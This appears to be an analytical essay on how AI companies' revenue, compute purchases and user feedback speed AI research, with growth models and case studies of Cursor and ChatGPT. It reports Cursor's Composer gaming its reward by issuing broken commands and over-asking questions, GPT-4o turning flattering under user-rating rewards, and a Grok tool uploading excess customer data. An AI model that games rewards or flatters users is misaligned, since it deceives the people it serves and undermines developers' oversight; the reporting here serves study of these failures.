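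DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, began with money from High-Flyer, its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. High-Flyer had spent around one billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in 2022. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the chip restrictions were the company's problem and money never had been. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released that December, would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. The estimate excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips.

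DeepSeek became a serious competitor without needing customers to pay for its early research. But it released its models and sold access cheaply, so unlike Safe Superintelligence, it was never without products. Building a strong model is also easier some months after the frontier companies have shown that it can be done.

Anthropic's compute bill was about $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, a useful figure to compare all these sums against.

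| Source of money | Amount | Days of Anthropic's compute it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's profit, 2024 | $100 billion | 940 |
| Anthropic's IPO, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 760 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 160 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 120 |
| Safe Superintelligence's funding by November 2025 | $3 billion | 28 |
| High-Flyer's A100 cluster | about $150 million | 1 to 2 |

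Developers could do frontier research without customers when a leading effort cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps when it cost a few billion. At Anthropic's present scale, only two of the funding sources on this list could replace customers: a company like Alphabet, or investors who expect very large sales. This makes the revenue channel more important in 2026 than it was in 2023, and more important to independent developers than to Google.

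### Customers and researchers compete for chips

The conflict over chips is sharpest when a product suddenly becomes popular, because a company cannot build a data centre in a week.

OpenAI faced this problem in March 2025, when a new image generator in ChatGPT attracted more users than it could handle. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had borrowed computing capacity from research and delayed other features. OpenAI did not publish how many chips it moved or for how long, so we don't know how much this slowed research.

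Companies also leave some of their customers' demand unmet, possibly to protect research. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models it could not offer because it lacked the capacity. Anthropic's customers saw a similar shortage in 2026. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* reports that the company acknowledged "inevitable strain" from rising demand, which made its service slower and less reliable at busy times. Anthropic could presumably have eased the strain by stopping more experiments.

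Renting more chips can ease the conflict, but it is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term agreements, about half its compute expense for the quarter. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, attributes this to higher demand for computing hardware than the company had expected. Anthropic's revenue and savings let it rent extra chips instead of taking all of them from its researchers.

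Such a purchase helps one company more than the industry, because the chips already exist and somebody else could have used them. Forlini describes agreements under which Anthropic can use up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. SpaceX competes with Anthropic by developing the Grok models, so it might otherwise have used some of those chips for its own research. The effect on frontier progress as a whole depends on whether the rent encourages SpaceX to buy more chips.

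Losing customers could speed up Anthropic's research for a while, until the company could no longer pay for its chips. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has leased its planes in advance and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. But unlike an airline with empty seats, a developer can use many of its idle chips for experiments. Based on the first-half figures, moving all the compute that serves customers to other uses would increase the compute available for those uses by up to 37%.

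Anthropic could keep paying for compute and continue its research for some time without customers. Nolan reports that at the end of September, before the IPO, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. Salaries and other costs would use up more of that money, and lenders might withdraw the credit if sales collapsed.

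### How long a sale takes to become a data centre

Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. This is probably the best single estimate of the delay between deciding to spend money on compute and having the chips. The actual range is wide:

| How the company gets compute | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Moving its own chips from customers to research, or back | days to weeks |
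| Renting existing chips at short notice | weeks to months |
| Ordering capacity from a cloud company | 12 to 18 months |
| Reserving capacity in future data centres | one to five years |

The last row comes from Anthropic's commitments. Forlini reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Construction itself can be faster. In Abilene, Texas, work on a site for OpenAI began in June 2024, and the first Nvidia equipment arrived about a year later. Elon Musk's xAI said it had built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building. A site also needs a power supply, and a developer may have to wait for chips already promised to other buyers.

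Companies order chips before customers' payments arrive. If they waited, each sale would take a year or more to affect research. If Anthropic kept to its usual schedule, it signed the contracts for most of the long-term capacity it used in the third quarter of 2026 between about January and September 2025, when its quarterly revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion. Excluding short-term rentals, its compute in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $4.8 billion, at least three times its quarterly revenue when it placed the orders.

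The chips arrived at about the same time as the revenue that paid for them, because Anthropic and its suppliers had bet on that revenue a year earlier. They bet too cautiously, so Anthropic had to rent another $5 billion of compute at high prices. If they had bet too much, Anthropic would have had more chips than its customers needed.

The delay affects how quickly different limits would work. If an internal-use limit began today, the developer would still receive the chips it has already contracted for, and new sales would help pay for more. A ban on release would not stop those chips from arriving either, at least while the developer could still pay for them, and it would free the chips that now serve customers. The revenue channel might therefore add little to leakage for the first year or so, and could even reduce it. Its contribution would grow over the following years, as a developer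 with sales kept ordering data centres that a developer without sales could not afford.

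## A growth model in which income from AI pays for more AI research

A company's accounts record what it earned and what it spent on chips, but estimating how much faster AI improves as a result requires a model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, AI speeds up its own development by doing research and by raising economic output, part of which pays for more research. Internal use mostly contributes through research and public release mostly through output, so the model can help estimate how much the increase in output would speed up AI progress on its own.

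### Harder research and two loops that could offset it

Growth economists usually assume that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. On this assumption, progress slows if the number of researchers stops growing.

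AI offers a way round the problem, because a company can buy more AI workers (computing power with a capable model running on it) much faster than a country can raise and train more people. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues imagine AI that can do 20% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Extra AI workers would then produce more goods and find more ideas.

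That sets off two loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector helps research in another. Better algorithms let existing chips run more AI workers. Some of those workers design better chips, which run still more AI workers, who can improve the algorithms further. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, people invest part of the extra output in chips, and the chips run more AI workers and train better models. Growth is "explosive" in the paper's sense when the growth rate itself keeps rising. This happens if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

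### The condition for explosive growth

The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

Suppose that several stocks build up over time, such as algorithms, chips and data. Let $M_{ij}$ be the elasticity of the yearly addition to stock $i$ with respect to the size of stock $j$. If having 1% more chips lets researchers add 0.5% more to algorithmic efficiency each year, for example, that entry in the table $M$ is 0.5. Growth is explosive when

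$$\rho(M) > 1$$

where $\rho(M)$ is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Roughly speaking, if all the stocks become 1% larger, in the right mix, the yearly additions to them become $\rho(M)$% larger. Above 1, the additions grow faster than the stocks, so percentage growth keeps rising.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, worked out what this means for AI development. With simpler symbols than theirs, growth is explosive when

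$$\frac{r\,a}{d} + y\,t + \frac{y\,a\,(x+k)}{d} > 1$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | percentage gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithms |
| $t$ | percentage gain in capability from 1% more training compute and data |
| $r$ | percentage gain in the speed of algorithmic discovery from 1% more capable AI, because AI does research |
| $y$ | percentage gain in income from 1% more capable AI |
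| $x$ | percentage gain in the speed of discovery from 1% more compute for experiments |
| $k$ | percentage gain in the speed of discovery from 1% more compute for running AI researchers |
| $d$ | percentage by which 1% better algorithms reduce the further proportional progress that the same effort brings |

The first term represents the loop in which AI improves algorithms and better algorithms improve AI. The second represents income spent on training compute and data, and the third represents income spent on compute for research. The formula assumes that 1% more income means 1% more spending on each kind of compute and on data.

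As a simple example, suppose we measure capability by effective compute and ignore data, so $a$ and $t$ are both 1. Suppose $d$ is also 1, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the percentage progress that the same effort brings. If $r$ is 0.2, $y$ is 0.4, and $x$ and $k$ are each 0.25, the three terms are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 0.8, so growth is not explosive.

Growth is still much faster than it would be without the loops. If the terms sum to $S$, and $S$ is below 1, the same equations imply that capability eventually grows $1/(1-S)$ times as fast as it would with a growing human research workforce alone, which here means 5 times as fast.

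| Which loops run | Research loop | Income buys training compute | Income buys research compute | Sum | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Research loop only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Economic loops only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Both, with AI that is better at research ($r$ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | explosive |

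The row with only the economic loops shows what would remain under an internal-use limit. AI no longer does research, so $r$ and $k$ are both zero, but revenue still pays for chips for training and for experiments that people design. With growth rates of 1, 2 and 5, leakage is $(2-1)/(5-1)$, or 25%.

That is surprisingly low, given that the economic loops alone add four times as much growth as the research loop alone. Most of the acceleration in the example comes from having both kinds of loop together, which the limit prevents. If AI is good enough at research to make growth explosive, the difference is even larger, because the limit would bring growth back to a steady rate of 2 and leakage would fall towards zero over a long enough period. The growth rates and the leakage are calculated from the equations using invented inputs, so they illustrate how the loops interact but are not evidence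 of how strong the loops are.

### Thirteen percent of tasks, and six years

In Davidson and colleagues' calibration, whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of national income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using historical estimates for the first two, they found that AI would have to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector to make growth explosive. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold.

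Chip research has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

The best-known result comes from a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in the other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

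A singularity here is a date at which the model's output becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making chips faster, and each doubling of chip speed halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. When a model has a singularity, something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, must limit growth before that date.

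Ord also shows that singularities are harder to reach than these models suggest. The equations treat feedback as continuous, but each trip round a real loop takes time. If each trip takes at least a year, at most six fit into six years. Each one adds a finite amount, so output stays finite however large the gains are. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks this is the more likely form of an intelligence explosion. His point applies especially to the economic loop, because new computing capacity often takes more than a year to arrive. Even if that loop is very strong, growth would probably accelerate for a while and then settle at a rate limited by how fast chip factories and data centres can be built.

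### The model without automated software research

The simulation has one setting for software research and another for the rest of the economy, which correspond loosely to internal use and public release. Fully preventing internal use would mean setting the software research value to zero, provided that outsiders did not take over the research.

If AI automated 5% of tasks in other sectors but none in software research, the published thresholds imply that growth would neither become explosive nor double. Explosive growth requires automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including software research, and doubling requires 8%. This is a deduction from the thresholds, not a simulation result. Without any AI in software research, the other sectors would have to automate more than 13% of their tasks for growth to become explosive.

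They might not need to automate much more than that, though, because hardware research contributes so much to AI progress. A limit on internal use would not affect a chip designer's work with a released model, because the designer is a customer. So public release contributes to part of the technological loop as well as the economic one. A sale to a chip company could contribute far more to AI progress than a sale of the same size to an insurer.

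The example in the previous table gives a similar answer for the economic loops alone. With $r$ and $k$ at zero, the condition becomes

$$y\left(t + \frac{a\,x}{d}\right) > 1$$

and, with the same inputs as before, $y$ would have to exceed 0.8. Income would have to rise by at least 0.8% for every 1% rise in effective compute.

### The case that ordinary work matters more than research

Epoch AI's early 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a reason to expect a lot from the economic loop. Its argument starts from the small share of past growth that came from research. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by 1.9% a year. Private research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and including public research raises the figure to about 0.4. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better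 equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

The American economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so if AI can do both, most of the potential income is from ordinary work. Epoch AI adds that companies often capture little of the value of their research, because others copy the results. It therefore expects developers to earn more from software that does routine office tasks than from models that help scientists.

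This means developers have a far larger market for public products than for research tools, and a limit on internal use would leave nearly all of their market open. Epoch AI also expects AI progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure. If that is right, leakage is high, because revenue pays for the infrastructure.

But the essay measures economic value, which is a poor guide to what speeds up AI. Research can be a small part of the economy and still account for most of the feedback, as the tenfold weight of hardware research in Davidson and colleagues' model illustrates. Most of AI's value could come from ordinary work while most of the acceleration comes from research.

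Later evidence has also weakened two of Epoch AI's supporting arguments. Epoch AI expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. But in 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work, while the effects on most other businesses were still hard to detect. Epoch AI also argued that AI coding tools had not dramatically accelerated research, which suggested bottlenecks. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

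Its argument that ideas have limited use without the computing power to test them has held up better. As evidence, Epoch AI points out that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each at three to four times a year.

### Bottlenecks

The 13% threshold depends heavily on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 13% of tasks and its work on them increases a thousandfold, output rises by a factor of $1000^{0.13}$, or about 2.5. A millionfold increase raises output about sixfold, and there is no upper limit.

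In practice, a company that can write unlimited software still needs people to decide what to write. Economists call tasks like this weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. This elasticity is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, but Epoch AI quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to tasks, unlimited AI work on 13% of them could raise output by at most about 38%.

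*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the main benefit of automation in American history was replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines, one task after another. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's preliminary projections have output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

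Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, since each newly automated task removes a bottleneck. The disagreement is then about how quickly AI will take over new tasks. Recent progress supports their view in software and mathematics, where AI has taken on much harder work each year, but it is less informative about jobs that involve physical work or dealing with other people.

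Research is also limited by how much of it must be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Standard growth models assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model, tools for dividing up and coordinating work have to improve too. If they improve more slowly than the research workforce grows, the explosion is slower. If they lag far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate once, with no further acceleration.

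These bottlenecks affect the two loops to different degrees. A shortage of compute for experiments makes leakage higher, because revenue relieves it. Trammell's constraint limits both loops, because more chips let a company run more experiments side by side but don't shorten a three-month training run unless the chips themselves get faster. Weak links in the wider economy mostly hold back the economic loop, because they keep customers from getting full value from the models they pay for.

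### Slow adoption

The thresholds count the tasks AI actually does, and that number can lag years behind the number it could do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

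Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable guess. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years up to 2030. Annual growth reaches 15% only in its extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

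Korinek also co-wrote the explosive-growth paper, and the two results are compatible. Passing the 13% threshold means only that growth has become self-reinforcing. Davidson and colleagues say that if the loops are only just strong enough, output could take many decades to reach the singularity. The national economic loop is therefore probably too slow to matter much when judging a limit on AI research over the next five years.

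### National output and one company's revenue

The economic loop also runs inside each AI company, so these companies don't have to wait for the national economy to grow. A developer's sales can grow many times over and pay for many more chips before the effect is visible in national statistics.

Revenue and output can also diverge because companies collect only part of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth far more to users than developers earn from them. A developer could therefore raise its income for years by charging for more of that value, even if its models' contribution to output stayed the same.

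Their figures allow a rough estimate of $y$, the response of income to capability. AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, $y$ is about $\ln 3 / \ln 13.5$, or 0.4. The true value is probably lower, because revenue also grew as people found uses for existing models. At 0.4, the economic loops have only half the strength needed to make growth explosive on their own, if the other inputs from the earlier example are about right.

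A single company's figures can differ greatly from the industry's. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which would put $y$ close to 1 and make its economic loop explosive without any AI research. But part of that growth may have come from winning customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, and the industry cannot grow that way. One company can also buy more chips without affecting their price much, but when every developer tries to, prices rise and each dollar of revenue buys less compute. Industry-wide figures are therefore the better guide to how fast frontier AI advances.

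Weak revenue from AI can also slow AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that if large investments in AI fail to generate revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms. An internal-use limit would be especially effective in that case, because AI researchers would be one of the few remaining sources of acceleration.

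Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the research loop was not yet self-sustaining. They estimated that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They compared this with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported, spread over the 16 points that Claude had gained since February 2025. That comes to about 9% a point, or roughly 0.6 of the required gain.

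Their calculation leaves out the economic loops. Adding 0.4 for the training compute that revenue buys would bring the total to about 1, the threshold, before counting any compute for research. Both numbers are probably too high, since the employees' estimate is likely exaggerated and better models did not cause all the growth in revenue. Still, the two loops could be self-sustaining together even if neither is on its own. If they are near that point, a limit on internal use could keep growth from becoming explosive, even while sales kept it well above the pace people could achieve without AI.

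## Cursor and ChatGPT: training models on users' reactions

Customers supply AI developers with training data directly whenever they accept, edit or reject what a model produces. In growth models, developers usually buy this data with their income instead. Feedback from users can improve a model much faster than revenue can. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, can turn its users' reactions into a new version of a model within hours.

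Cursor has published detailed accounts of how it trains models on users' reactions. OpenAI has published a similar account of a ChatGPT update in which users' reactions helped make the model worse.

### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next. It runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer can accept any suggestion it shows by pressing Tab. In September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

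RL stands for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned the most. Here the rewards come from users. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

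$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and no others. Cursor can change the threshold by changing the reward values. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things.

To improve the model, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

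$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$. On the right, $s$ is the code the user is working on, $a$ is what the model does, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model does $a$ given $s$. Changing the weights in this direction makes suggestions that earned a positive reward a little more likely and those that earned a negative reward a little less likely.

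The average must cover suggestions from the current version of the model. Once the weights change, the model makes different suggestions, so earlier reactions are slightly out of date. Cursor therefore has to send each new version to users and collect their reactions before it can take the next training step. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. A company that trains this way needs a product that people are using during training, because it can't buy the data once and keep reusing it.

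The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would again accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Almost all the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but this doesn't mean the model became much better at writing code.

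### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In March 2026 they described a way to train on real users instead:

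1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version of Composer.
2. It converts their reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it sends the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

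The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Composer's code remained in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a product that already works, but much smaller than those expected from a new generation of model.

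Composer also found ways to increase its reward without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so a broken command, which earns 0, gives a higher reward on average. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

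The second trick depended on how users reacted to Composer's edits, which determined part of the reward. Users couldn't reject an edit that Composer hadn't made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. A good agent should sometimes ask, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of responses that included edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

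Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where cheating just produces a higher score. People with work to do notice when an agent stops helping, but this only protects against tricks that users dislike.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users liked the updated model, but it was bad for some of them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

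OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller explanation. OpenAI first trains a new version to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

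Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score as long as the thumbs signal has less than a third of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody chose to make the model flattering.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it was bad at catching a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of something else.

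OpenAI still said that thumbs ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Cursor has an advantage here because programmers often find out quickly whether code works. If an edit is still in the project later, that is some evidence that it was good, whereas a thumbs-up records only how someone felt about an answer at the time. AI developers most need users' reactions in subjects without automatic checks, such as personal advice, but those are also the subjects where users have the most trouble telling a good answer from a pleasing one.

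### Training on votes from Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a small controlled experiment on how much data from users can improve a model, and on which tasks. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers whose models take part can collect the questions. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere, each for the same amount of training. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

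The researchers then gave each copy 500 difficult questions from Arena users and compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers in place of human voters. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
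| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that the gains did not generalise beyond the Arena. Some of the gains may have come from familiarity with the questions, because Arena users often repeat them. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

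The experiment can't show that user data is useless outside the Arena. Models learn most of the facts that MMLU tests before this stage of training, so perhaps no mixture of examples would have raised the score much. The Arena data also replaced math and code examples. The model with 30% Arena data scored lower on MMLU than the one with 70%, which suggests some of the differences are noise. A test of open-ended work outside the Arena would have been more informative. Still, a developer that judged these models by the Arena alone would have greatly overestimated their progress.

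Access to this data is also very unequal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it. A company gets more data by putting more models on the site. When the Cohere experimenters went from one version to three, their share of the collected questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Which data companies may use

A developer's own products produce far more data, but the developer can't train on all of it. Many companies now train on individual customers' data unless those customers opt out, and don't train on business customers' data.

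Anthropic adopted this opt-out arrangement in August 2025. It had previously trained on conversations only if users had turned on the setting that allowed it (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had until 8 October to decide, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic keeps the data of people who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else.

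The coding assistant GitHub Copilot followed in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Cursor's rule depends on a setting rather than the type of customer, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Product | Data the company may train on | Data it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chats and coding sessions on Free, Pro and Max plans, unless the user refuses | Work, government and education plans, and all API use |
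| GitHub Copilot | Prompts, suggestions and surrounding code on Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless the user refuses | Business and Enterprise plans |
| Cursor | Code, prompts and editing actions with Privacy Mode off | Everything with Privacy Mode on |

Because of these exclusions, the customers who pay for most of the computing power may contribute little of the data. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, and it doesn't train on API use under these terms. It can still learn from its business customers in other ways, such as when they complain or leave.

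The exclusions also skew the usable data toward students and hobbyists and away from large companies' private code, which is a big part of professional programming. GitHub, whose models had previously learned from public data and hand-written code samples, partly solved this by training on data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. This raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions in several programming languages.

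A very large company can thus get some usage data without any customers. A limit on internal use might not prevent this, because most Microsoft programmers don't do AI research. For a smaller developer like Anthropic or Cursor, public release is the only way to get reactions from millions of people.

### Cursor's data and SpaceX's Grok models

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through its SpaceXAI unit, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports that the price was $60 billion and that Elon Musk told Cursor's staff the same day that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November.

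SpaceX was using Cursor's data before the purchase was complete. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together and released it in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and how developers work with agents. Real-time training needs fresh reactions, but a record of someone working through a difficult bug can stay useful for years as an example for models to imitate.

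If users have turned off Privacy Mode, Cursor's terms let it use their data to "train our models", a phrase broad enough to cover a jointly built model. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, found the same wording in September, after the purchase. But the arrangement has caused some concern inside Cursor. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an inquiry that began after a potential problem was discovered during the development of SpaceX's personal agent, Grok Bot.

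Two other incidents in 2026 gave customers reasons to withhold their data. In July, an earlier SpaceXAI coding tool, also called Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes during a test task that needed only 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Then an attacker copied records of coding-agent sessions that Cursor had shared with a supplier, as Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained in November. Most of the records dated from 2025, all came from sessions with Privacy Mode off, and a few contained passwords or keys. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users with Privacy Mode off, but incidents like this could persuade many more people to turn it on.

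Rival developers worry about Cursor's data too, because its users also work with other companies' models. In August, OpenAI planned to withdraw its models from Cursor, saying in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision in December under a new deal.

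It is hard to tell how much the data has helped Grok. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* credits the model's improvement to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 37.6% on a test of long tasks in a command-line terminal, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 57.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic has its own coding product and usage data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Cursor's data. But it suggests that buying one of the best collections of coding data was not enough to match the leading models.

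### Synthetic tasks and paid experts

Cursor's training choices are further evidence that usage data has limits. During training, its Composer 2.5 model, released in May 2026, became able to solve most of its training problems and had little left to learn from them, so Cursor created harder ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

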